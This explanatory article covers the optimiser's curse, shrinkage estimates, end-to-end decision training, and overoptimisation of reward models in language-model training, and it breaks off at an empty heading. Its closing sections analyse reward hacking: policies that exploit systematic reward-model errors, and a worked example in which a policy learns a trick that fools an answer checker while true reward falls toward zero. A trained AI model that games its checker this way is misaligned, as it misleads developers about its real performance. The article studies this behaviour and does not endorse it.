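# Overoptimisation of proxy rewards and amplified estimation error in learned systems

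## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Designers of automated systems can seldom directly measure the *true reward*, the value they want the system to achieve, so they optimise a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for it. For example, a company that trains a chatbot wants helpful answers but optimises for a score that predicts which answers people will prefer. The score is an estimate and contains error. If optimisation goes far enough, a higher proxy reward can bring a lower true reward. Machine-learning researchers call this failure *overoptimisation*.

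Decision analysts face a simpler, related problem. An analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than that estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats it as the same effect as "post-decision surprise" in management research and the "winner's curse" in economics, where the highest bidder in an auction is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

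Researchers understand the curse well for procedures that first estimate the value of each option and then choose one. It is less clear how far the same reasoning applies to language models, which are trained directly to raise a noisy score. That depends on what the curse implies and on the assumptions behind it.

### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler give an example, reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), in which an analyst chooses among three options whose true values are all zero. The analyst doesn't know this and has one estimate of each option's value. The errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, and the largest of three draws from that distribution averages 0.85. The highest estimate therefore exceeds the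 chosen option's true value by 0.85 on average.

The *optimistic bias* is the average amount by which the chosen option's score exceeds its true value. It grows with the size of the errors. If three investments are equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of $1 million, the winning estimate will be too high by about $850,000 on average.

The bias grows more slowly as options are added. It is 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values for larger sets, including 2.04 for 30 options and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 options the bias is about 3.24, half the expected gap between the largest and smallest of 1,000 draws in SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*. Even with ten billion options it would be only about 6.4, because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution.

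The direction of the bias does not depend on the errors being normal or the true values being equal. Ben-Haim's proof compares the option with the highest estimate (the winner) to the option with the highest true value (the best option). The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best option's error averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and its identity does not depend on the estimates. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more.

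The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but considerably more slowly than Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper suggested. They also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error in the simulation produced the wrong figures, which Ben-Haim's notes still repeat. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct ones. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the bias is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and with a spacing of two, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

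Errors that the options share also weaken the effect. Two plans for developing an oil field may rest on the same estimate of the oil in place. A mistake in that estimate shifts both plans' values in the same direction, so picking the plan with the higher value doesn't favour overestimates of the oil. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time, and the analyst then picks an option with an estimate that is too high. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the bias disappears.

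### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it, by Bayes' rule, with a *prior*: a probability distribution for the true value before the estimate arrives. The analyst then ranks the options by the expected values that result. When both the true value and the error are normal, the calculation reduces to one fraction. Let X be the true value and Z an independent error, so that the estimate is X + Z. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that an estimate of size c implies an expected true value of

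E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The term in brackets is the estimate's excess over its own mean. The fraction is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences in value, and the expected true value exceeds the mean by only that share of the excess. If true values and errors have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and an estimate 3 above the mean implies an expected true value 1.5 above the mean. If the errors have three times the variance of the true values, the same estimate implies an expected true value only 0.75 above the mean. In the example of the three worthless options, the true values do not vary, so the fraction is zero and the analyst should ignore the estimates. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within a narrow range.

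An unbiased estimate is right on average over many estimates of the same option. But the analyst chooses after seeing the estimates, and so needs a figure that is right on average over all the true values that could lie behind them. The Bayesian figure has this property, which removes the curse because picking the highest figure then introduces no further bias.

The remedy needs a sound prior and known error variances, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst is supposed to get them. One partial answer is to infer the prior from the options themselves. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives an example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labelled with an estimate of how many. The first box's label, 50, is exact. The other nine labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, each of which is the true number of coins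 plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die.

The difference between two such rolls has a variance of 66.5, and the nine printed figures have a variance of about 71.5 around their mean of 48.6. Real differences between the boxes would then account for only about 7% of the spread, so the formula lowers the highest figure, 60, to roughly 49, just below the certain 50. The margin is thin because nine boxes give only a rough prior, but taking the 50 is the correct decision, since every box held 45 coins.

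Shrinkage changed the ranking here because one estimate was much more reliable than the others. If every option has the same prior and error variance, the formula pulls all the estimates towards the same mean by the same fraction, so their order does not change. The order can change if some estimates are noisier than others, or if the analyst has reason to expect some options to be better before seeing any estimates.

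Comparisons with the status quo are a common case of the latter kind. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that propose changes to themselves, measure the effect of each, and adopt the best one if it appears to be an improvement. Suppose that a change makes the system worse by e, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. About one measurement in six will still be positive, and those measurements will be too high by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change will look like an improvement of about half of e. If most proposed changes are harmful, a sensible prior would imply a threshold for adoption well above zero.

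The problem is worse when error variances are unknown and very unequal, because an extreme estimate may then mean that the option belongs to an unreliable group. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which the most successful performers tend to come from settings where early luck compounds, so exceptional success can indicate lower merit than moderate success does. The simple formula excludes this possibility because it uses a single fixed fraction.

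### Disappointment and regret

An estimate can be too high without leading to a bad decision. The harm from a bad decision is measured by *regret*, the true value lost by taking the chosen option instead of the best one. When three options are all worth zero, the optimistic bias is 0.85 but the regret is zero, since no other choice would have done better. When the true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. A wrong choice loses either 1 or 2 standard deviations of value, so the average regret is between 0.27 and 0.54, compared with 1 for picking at random. The analyst is therefore right to use the estimates, even though the result will tend to be disappointing.

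In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) also argues that the error lies in taking the winning estimates at face value when valuing the optimiser's decisions, not in the decisions themselves.

The distinction holds up as the search widens. Suppose that true values and errors are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the analyst picks the highest of n estimates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the general formula for splitting the winning estimate into a real part and an illusory part, and with equal variances the split is half and half. The expected maxima quoted earlier then yield these averages:

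| Number of options | Winning estimate | True value of the winner | True value of the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

As the number of options grows from 3 to 1,000, the optimistic bias rises from 0.60 to 2.29. Regret also rises, because the best of 1,000 options is much better than the best of three and the analyst often misses it. But the option the analyst chooses is worth nearly four times as much with 1,000 options as with three. The wider search is therefore better for anyone who cares about outcomes rather than forecast accuracy, if it requires no extra resources.

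Under these assumptions, the curse does not imply that optimising harder makes things worse. The shrinkage formula is an upward-sloping straight line, so a higher estimate always implies a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues point out that if independent noise of this kind were the only defect in a language model's proxy reward, true reward would keep rising with the proxy. In their experiments, the stand-in for true reward rose and then fell, so at least one of the assumptions must fail there.

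Optimistic bias causes a separate problem when people rely on the estimate itself, for example to set a budget or to support a published claim. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed research on decision rules learned from data. It found that researchers by default use a fitted model to estimate how much a rule would improve outcomes, and that few correct for the winner's curse.

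### How a language model acquires a proxy reward

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the system being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A language model is a policy that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) follows a common simplification and treats the whole response as a single output. The policy then assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the model before optimisation against the proxy.

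No formula can measure whether a response is helpful, so developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. Its training data usually consist of pairwise preferences. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Such judgements give an order and no quantities, and developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from paired comparisons, to turn them into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the formula sets the probability that a person prefers A at

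P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula. Only the difference between two scores enters the calculation, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Gao and colleagues fix the zero point by convention, setting the initial policy's average score to 0.

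In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the training algorithm repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model's score is the proxy reward. Lambert cautions in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that even with near-perfect training, a reward model's score at best correlates with how well the chatbot serves its users. Gao and colleagues note that the preferences people record can also differ from what they really want, since a labeller may choose a response that only appears to do what was asked. Both works connect overoptimisation with Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

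Developers can also optimise against a reward model without changing the policy's parameters. In *best-of-n* sampling, they draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. They are in almost exactly the same position as Smith and Winkler's analyst, with responses as the options and reward-model scores as the estimates. However, the analyst's errors are independent noise of a known size, while a reward model can make the same mistake about every response of a certain type. *From Curiosity to Caution* warns that best-of-n is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical responses from the policy.

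Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has moved a policy by its *KL divergence* from the reference policy. For each response the new policy produces, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a new policy drops responses that made up half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence directly from the number of samples, n, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000.

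## Forecast-then-optimise and end-to-end training compared

A reward model can be wrong because its developers had too few judgements to train it on, or because the judgements do not reflect the true reward. Operations researchers have studied the shortage of data separately, in decision problems where every record shows a true outcome. Their results show how end-to-end training affects estimation error when data are limited but accurate.

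A standard test case is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a shop has to order stock before it knows the demand. Suppose each unsold unit costs 1, each unit of unmet demand costs 5, and the shop has a record of demand on n past days. The shop can calculate what any order would have cost on each of those days, so it can score every possible decision on true outcomes, but only on n of them. Researchers in this field usually minimise cost instead of maximising reward, so an optimistic bias here means a decision's cost looks lower than it is.

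### Three ways to turn data into a decision

In *forecast-then-optimise*, which much of the literature calls estimate-then-optimise, the analyst starts with a family of probability distributions, such as all normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst fits the family to the data, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The analyst uses the costs only after the fitting, to compute the decision with the lowest expected cost under the fitted distribution.

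*Integrated estimation and optimisation* uses the same family but fits it differently. For each candidate parameter value, the analyst finds the decision that would be best if that value were correct, then calculates what that decision would have cost on average over the past records. The analyst keeps the value whose decision has the lowest average cost, even if that value describes demand poorly.

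*Direct end-to-end fitting* fits a decision rule to the records without estimating a probability distribution. The analyst chooses a type of rule, such as a neural network that takes the weather forecast and returns an order, and adjusts its parameters to minimise the average cost on the records. In the simplest version, *sample average approximation*, the only parameter is the decision itself, so the shop picks the single order that would have cost least over the recorded days.

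Integrated estimation and direct fitting are both forms of end-to-end training, since both adjust parameters to improve the score that the resulting decision receives. In *End-to-End Learning for Stochastic Optimization*, Rychener, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) likewise call a decision model end-to-end if it is trained on the task loss.

The procedures can give different orders from the same records. With these costs, the best order is the quantity that covers demand on five days in six. If demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1, that quantity is 0.97 above the mean. An analyst who knows the distribution's shape and standard deviation and forecasts first will average past demand and add 0.97. Sample average approximation does not use the shape of the distribution. It picks the quantity that would have covered demand on five-sixths of the past days.

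### Why a better forecast can give a worse decision

The case for end-to-end training is that decision-makers care about the quality of their decisions, while forecasting methods minimise forecast error. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes. One route always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather, which the traveller observes before setting out. The traveller should switch routes where the expected cost of the uncertain route crosses 1, which happens near x = 1. A least-squares fit follows the data closely overall but crosses 1 at x = 4, so a traveller who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another fit is much less accurate overall but crosses 1 near x = 1, so it leads to nearly optimal decisions.

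Least squares penalises errors wherever they occur, but the traveller's choice depends only on whether the forecast cost is above or below 1. If the uncertain route costs 3 and the forecast is 1.2, the squared error is 3.24, but the traveller still takes the right route and loses nothing. If the route costs 0.9 and the forecast is 1.1, the squared error is only 0.04, but the traveller takes the wrong route and loses 0.1.

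*Decision-focused learning* trains the forecasting model on this loss, the regret of the decision that the forecast leads to. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the route unchanged but occasionally switches it, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the route switches. Training methods that follow the slope of the loss get no information from the flat parts, so researchers use smoother substitutes, and Liu describes a range of them.

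*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) studies a common version of forecast-then-optimise, in which the analyst predicts the average of each uncertain quantity and puts those averages into the cost formula. Even if the analyst knows every average exactly, as the paper assumes, the method can lead to poor decisions when the quantities are correlated and the formula combines them nonlinearly.

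Suppose the cost of serving customers from a depot is the travel time multiplied by the number of deliveries. Both numbers are 3 on half of all days and 1 on the other half. Each averages 2, so the forecast cost is 2 × 2 = 4. The real average cost is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, because long journeys coincide with high demand. An analyst who relies on the forecast will wrongly reject another depot with a fixed cost of 4.5. End-to-end training avoids this mistake because it scores each choice of depot by its actual cost.

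Cameron and colleagues prove that the two-stage method is optimal if the cost formula is linear in the predicted quantities. If the formula multiplies pairs of them, the two-stage decision can be worse than the end-to-end one by an arbitrarily large factor, because the two-stage method passes only averages to the optimiser. In their simulations of facility location, the gap widens as the correlation between travel time and demand increases. An analyst can avoid this problem by forecasting the joint distribution of travel time and demand, or their product, and the version of forecast-then-optimise defined above does pass on a whole distribution. Cameron and colleagues also show that end-to-end training does not always find the best decision.

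### Optimistic bias in end-to-end training

End-to-end training optimises for the right quantity, but it uses the same records to choose a decision and to score it. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, calculate the resulting optimistic bias for a wide class of procedures. For direct end-to-end fitting without constraints, the decision's true cost exceeds its cost on the training data by an average of approximately

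Tr(I⁻¹J) / n,

where n is the number of records and the error in the approximation shrinks faster than 1/n. I and J are matrices with one row and one column for each parameter. Both describe the situation at the parameter values that would be best if data were unlimited.

The matrix I contains the second derivatives of the expected cost, which measure how steeply that cost rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Each record's gradient gives the direction and rate at which the cost on that record changes with the parameters. At the best values these gradients average to zero, and J is their covariance matrix. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The bias is therefore large if the gradients vary widely between records and the expected cost rises only slowly as the parameters move away from their best values.

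The formula is a special case of a more general one, which multiplies two effects for each record and averages the products. The first effect is how far the record moves the fitted parameters, and the second is how much that movement lowers the cost on the same record. A record contributes to the bias only if it has both effects. In unconstrained end-to-end fitting, any record that moves the parameters also lowers its own cost, because it influences them only through that cost and shifts them in a direction that reduces it. In forecast-then-optimise, an unusual record pulls the forecast towards itself, but the resulting change in the decision may barely affect the cost on that record.

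For example, suppose that each record is a point in d dimensions, with variance s² in each dimension and no correlation between dimensions. The decision is also a point, and its loss on a record is half the squared distance between the two. The gradient is the decision minus the record, so J is s² times the identity matrix. The matrix of second derivatives, I, is the identity. The trace of I⁻¹J is therefore d s², and the bias is d s²/n.

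In this case, the decision with the lowest training cost is the average of the records. Its average cost is ½ d s²(1 − 1/n) on those records and ½ d s²(1 + 1/n) on new ones, a difference of d s²/n. With 10 dimensions, a variance of 1 and 100 records, its average cost is 4.95 on the training records and 5.05 on new ones, while the best possible decision costs 5.00.

Half of the optimistic bias in this example is therefore regret. Compared with the best decision's true loss, the fitted decision's true loss is 0.05 higher and its training score is 0.05 lower. The same split holds approximately for any smooth, unconstrained end-to-end fit, if regret is measured against the best rule in the chosen family. End-to-end training on true outcomes amplifies estimation error, in that it produces both regret and an overly low training score, but both effects shrink in proportion to 1/n.

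A procedure with a smaller optimistic bias can still produce a worse decision. Iyengar and colleagues compare the procedures on a portfolio of two assets with correlated returns, using a forecasting model that wrongly treats the returns as independent. Forecast-then-optimise has a smaller optimistic bias than either form of end-to-end training, because each record's influence on the forecast does less to lower the cost measured on that record. Yet with unlimited data it would choose a portfolio with an expected cost of about 0.69, while both end-to-end procedures would reach the minimum of about 0.65. Selecting the procedure whose estimated cost was closest to its actual cost would therefore give the worst portfolio.

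More parameters tend to increase the bias, because a single record can then change the fit more. Constraints on the decision reduce it. Iyengar and colleagues estimate the bias from the data and add it to the training loss. They call the result the *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. It generalises the Akaike information criterion, which corrects a model's apparent fit for the number of parameters.

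### Which procedure has the lower regret

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that the procedure giving the best decision depends on whether the family of distributions is well specified, meaning that it contains the distribution that generated the data.

If the family is well specified, the regret of all three procedures falls to zero at a rate of 1/n as the sample size n grows. For large n, forecast-then-optimise has the lowest regret, followed by integrated estimation and then sample average approximation. This ranking applies to the whole distribution of regret and not just its average, so forecast-then-optimise is the least likely to exceed any given level of regret, although procedures tie in special cases.

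The reason is that near the best decision, regret is approximately proportional to the squared error in the parameters. By the Cramér-Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the smallest such error possible in large samples. Integrated estimation fits the same parameters less precisely because it uses the data only through the costs. It still has an advantage over sample average approximation because it chooses only among decisions that would be optimal under some member of a correct family.

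In the shop with one product, if demand has a standard deviation of 1, average demand over n past days has a variance of 1/n. The quantity that would have met demand on five-sixths of those days has a variance of about 2.2/n, because it depends mainly on the few records near that level. Sample average approximation therefore has about 2.2 times the average regret of forecast-then-optimise. Integrated estimation has the same regret as sample average approximation here, because with one parameter and one decision it chooses the same order quantity.

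If the family is misspecified, the ranking reverses. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes demand has a standard deviation of 2. Forecast-then-optimise then adds 1.93 to the mean instead of 0.97, and more data will not correct the mistake. The order costs about 2.0 on average, against a minimum of 1.5. Integrated estimation avoids the extra cost by estimating a mean 0.97 too low, which is a bad forecast but leads to the right order.

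Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With unlimited data, sample average approximation has no regret, because no wrong assumption restricts its decisions. Integrated estimation finds the best decision that the wrong distribution family allows. Forecast-then-optimise finds the distribution in that family with the smallest KL divergence from the true one, and the resulting decision is never better than the one from integrated estimation and is often worse.

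Their experiments used simulated data and the same costs of 1 and 5 as above. In the main newsvendor experiment, five products had mean demands of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, each with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst knew that the means were in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5 and had to estimate only their scale. In the misspecified version, the analyst also wrongly assumed standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The theorems describe large samples, but the predicted rankings appeared in both versions with only 10 to 50 records. They also appeared when the researchers capped the total order at 40 units and when demand depended on observed features, though the experiment with features compared only forecast-then-optimise and integrated estimation.

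Using the wrong standard deviations would raise costs substantially in this set-up, even with unlimited data. Sample average approximation would reach the minimum expected cost, about 7.5 for the five products together, while forecast-then-optimise would cost about 15.1 and integrated estimation about 14.3. Integrated estimation improves little on forecast-then-optimise because it can adjust only one number for all five products. End-to-end training therefore does little to compensate for a bad model if the model is also inflexible.

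Elmachtoub and colleagues also varied the assumed standard deviations gradually from the correct values to the wrong ones. Forecast-then-optimise remained the best procedure when the model was nearly correct, but the order gradually reversed as the error grew. A portfolio experiment with two assets that differed in average return and risk gave the same two rankings. The misspecified model in that experiment swapped the two assets' risks.

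#### Linear problems

Forecast-then-optimise can have a larger advantage in linear problems, where each amount chosen is multiplied by an uncertain unit cost and the results are added up. In route planning, for example, the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, start with a simple case in which the decision is a number between −1 and 1 and its unit cost is a feature x plus noise. The feature is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The best decision is −1 if x is positive and 1 if x is negative. The analyst knows that the expected unit cost is x minus some constant but has to estimate the constant, whose true value is zero.

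Forecast-then-optimise estimates the constant by subtracting the average observed cost from the average of x. Its expected regret is σ²/2n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. End-to-end training looks for the constant whose decisions would have had the lowest total cost on the data. But all constants between two neighbouring observed values of x lead to the same decisions on every record, so the data can't distinguish between them. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 records, regret fell roughly as n⁻¹ for forecast-then-optimise and as n^(−2/3) for end-to-end training. At those rates, a thousand times as much data would divide regret by 1,000 for forecast-then-optimise and by 100 for end-to-end training.

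The general rates depend on how often the best two options nearly tie. Hu and colleagues describe this with a number α, which is higher when near-ties are rarer. With a well-specified family of limited complexity, and ignoring logarithmic factors, their regret bounds shrink as n^(−(1+α)/2) for forecast-then-optimise and n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for end-to-end training. The simple case has α = 1, which gives the two rates in the simulations. If α is 0, which allows arbitrarily many near-ties, both rates are n^(−1/2).

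They then tested route planning on a grid of 40 roads, where each road's cost was a complicated polynomial of five features. Exact end-to-end training was too hard to compute, so they used one of the smoother substitutes. With a correct forecasting model, forecast-then-optimise had lower regret. With a model that was wrongly linear in the features, end-to-end training did better, but its decisions were still poor. A third model was flexible enough to approximate the true costs but could not match them exactly. With this model, forecast-then-optimise performed almost as well as it had with the correct one, and it had lower regret than end-to-end training.

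The flexible model is probably the most relevant to practice, since analysts rarely know the correct formula. Its results suggest that improving the forecasting model often improves decisions more than switching to end-to-end training. However, Elmachtoub and colleagues caution that a correct model may need so many parameters that a small, wrong one gives better decisions when data are scarce. Their theorems also assume that the data can determine each parameter, so they do not apply to large neural networks.

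Liu attributes both the strengths and the weaknesses of end-to-end training to the loss of much of the information in the data when forecasts are turned into decisions and decisions into costs. This loss helps if the model is wrong, because training can ignore errors that do not affect the decision, but it makes the estimates less precise if the model is right.

### What fresh data can correct

An analyst can remove the optimistic bias from a reported cost by scoring the decision on records not used to choose it. In the ten-dimensional example, this would raise the average reported cost from 4.95 to the true cost of 5.05, but the decision and its regret of 0.05 would stay the same. Holding back records for testing can even make the decision worse. If the analyst fits it on only 50 of the 100 records, the true cost rises to 5.10.

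Better scores can improve decisions indirectly, if the analyst uses them to choose among several fitted rules. Iyengar and colleagues tested this on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 records, where the analyst chose how strongly to guard against errors in the data. The cost on the training data underestimated the true cost at every setting. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the rule on four-fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, overestimated it because each fit used fewer records. The Optimizer's Information Criterion, which used all the records for fitting, followed the true cost closely enough to identify the best setting.

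Fresh records help only if analysts can tell from them what the chosen decision would have led to, as they can in the newsvendor problem. But an agency that sends a refugee to one city never learns whether that person would have found work in another. Analysts usually fill this gap with a fitted model's predictions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers and found that 53 did so.

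The papers that defended the practice gave four main reasons: the model was accurate and stable on held-out data, the historical decisions were random, the model family was rich enough to contain the truth, or the policy was chosen with one model and evaluated with another trained on separate data. Splitting the data removes the part of the curse that Smith and Winkler described, because the random errors in the two samples are independent, but it does not remove errors that both models share.

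*Regularisation* is one source of shared errors. Developers of flexible models usually pull estimates towards zero where data are sparse, so that the model does not fit noise. Suppose an agency's usual programme changes a client's income by −2, an effect that is clear in the data, and a rarely used alternative changes it by −10. A regularised model with few records of the alternative might estimate its effect as close to 0. The learned policy then switches clients to the alternative for an expected gain of about 2, but the real result is a loss of 8. A second model, regularised in the same way and trained on separate data with equally few records of the alternative, will also predict a gain of about 2.

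*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives a mathematical example in which regularisation produces arbitrarily large false gains even though all four justifications hold. A separate example shows that a misspecified model can do the same, however much data the analyst has. Such a model can be accurate on the historical data but wrong about the decisions the new policy favours, because those decisions may be rare in the data.

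The paper also simulates refugee placement, using data designed to resemble a real programme, except that no placement policy could improve on random assignment. Standard model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee placement had estimated gains of 22% to 75% with similar methods. The simulation shows that the method could have produced figures of that size without any real effect, though it does not prove that the published gains were false. After seeing the critique, one of the research groups produced new estimates that do not depend on a model of outcomes.

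The paper instead recommends *inverse probability weighting* on held-out data. The analyst uses only the cases where the historical decision matches the new policy's choice, and divides each outcome by the historical probability of that decision. If the agency had assigned people to ten cities at random, about one case in ten would match, and each match would count ten times. The method needs no predictions of unobserved outcomes, so there are no prediction errors for the policy to exploit. However, the analyst needs to know the historical probabilities, and the estimates become very noisy if there are many options and few matches.

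### When the score itself is wrong

The theorems on bias and regret assume that the data record true costs. Under that assumption, end-to-end training approaches the best rule in the chosen family as records accumulate, and the optimistic bias disappears. If the analyst replaced the true cost with a proxy, the theorems would still hold, but every quantity in them would refer to the proxy. The formula of Iyengar and colleagues would give the gap between the proxy scores on training data and fresh data, and the regret in the theorems of Elmachtoub and colleagues would be a loss of proxy reward. Neither result would measure the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

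Whether end-to-end training corrects for measurement error can depend on whether the training data include true outcomes. In an example from Rychener and colleagues, an operator has to decide how much power to generate from other sources, but can observe a wind farm's output only through a noisy meter. Rychener and colleagues prove that if the training data pair each meter reading with the true output, standard end-to-end training approximates the decision that minimises the expected loss given the reading. If the output and the meter's errors are both normally distributed, this means pulling each reading towards the average output by the same formula as in Smith and Winkler's remedy. The operator does not have to specify a prior, because the training data supply it. But if the data contained only meter readings, and the operator trained on those as though they were the true output, the decision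 rule would not correct for the meter's errors.

Developers who train a language model against a reward model are closer to the operator who has only the readings. They can generate and score as many responses as their computing resources allow, so the shortage of scored examples that causes the bias and regret in these theorems is no longer the main problem. However, scoring more responses does not remove the reward model's errors. Testing the trained policy on new prompts with the same reward model does not expose them either, because the test repeats the errors that the policy learned to exploit.

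## When noise in a reward averages out and when it is exploited

A reward model gives a response the same score every time, so its errors repeat. A human judge who is merely inconsistent may rate the same response too high one day and too low the next. The formula for the training update explains why reinforcement learning responds very differently to these two kinds of error.

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy assigns to a response y, and let r(y) be the response's true reward. The policy's average true reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all possible responses. Training moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises this average fastest, which is its gradient:

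∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇ln π(y)].

E stands for an average over responses sampled from the policy. In practice, the algorithm samples some responses and pushes up the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. If the score contains an error e, the expected update becomes

E[r(y) ∇ln π(y)] + E[e ∇ln π(y)].

Suppose e is drawn again each time a response is scored and averages zero for every response. The second term is then zero, so the expected update is the same as with the true reward. Individual updates vary more, but the extra variation averages out over many samples. If e is instead a fixed function of the response, e(y), the second term equals ∇E[e(y)], the direction that raises the average error fastest. Training then increases r + e, which is raised as much by a response that the proxy overrates by 1 as by a response that is truly better by 1.

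Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and another has 0.8, but the second receives a score 0.5 too high. If the error happens only once, later scores will correct it and the policy will settle on the first response. If the error is permanent, the second response will always score 1.3, so the policy will settle on it and lose 0.2 in true reward.

Many real errors are part random and part systematic. A labeller's scores may vary randomly from day to day and also tend to favour long answers. The random variation averages out, but the policy can exploit the preference for length. A permanent error is harmless only if it is equal for all responses, because then the policy can't gain from it by changing what it produces.

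### A checker with known error rates

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), developers replace the reward model with an automatic checker. The checker compares a mathematical answer with an answer key or runs a program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

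Suppose that a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, whatever they contain. If r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is

0.1(1 − r) + 0.8r = 0.1 + 0.7r.

The expected score rises linearly with accuracy, so the policy that is correct most often still has the highest expected score. The 0.1 is the same for all responses and has no effect on the expected update, while the 0.7 shrinks it. For any constant error rates, the multiplier is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. The score is misleading as a measure of performance, since a policy that is always right would score only 0.8, but it does not lead training in the wrong direction.

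The conclusion changes if the false-positive rate depends on the response. Suppose that the policy makes honest attempts 99% of the time and is right in 60% of them, for an expected score of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52. In the remaining 1% of responses it uses a trick that always gives a wrong answer but fools the checker 90% of the time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe an idealised update that multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its score and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a step size of 1, each update multiplies the odds of the trick by exp(0.9 − 0.52), or about 1.46. If the accuracy of honest attempts stays at 60%, the policy changes as follows:

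| Updates | Share of responses using the trick | Average score | True reward | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 12% |
| 12 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 67% |
| 24 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90% |

Testing the checker before training would have shown a false-positive rate of 12%, barely above the harmless constant rate of 10%. A model that learned to solve the problems would still have an incentive to exploit the checker, because even perfect honest answers would score only 0.8.

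### Experiments with random errors

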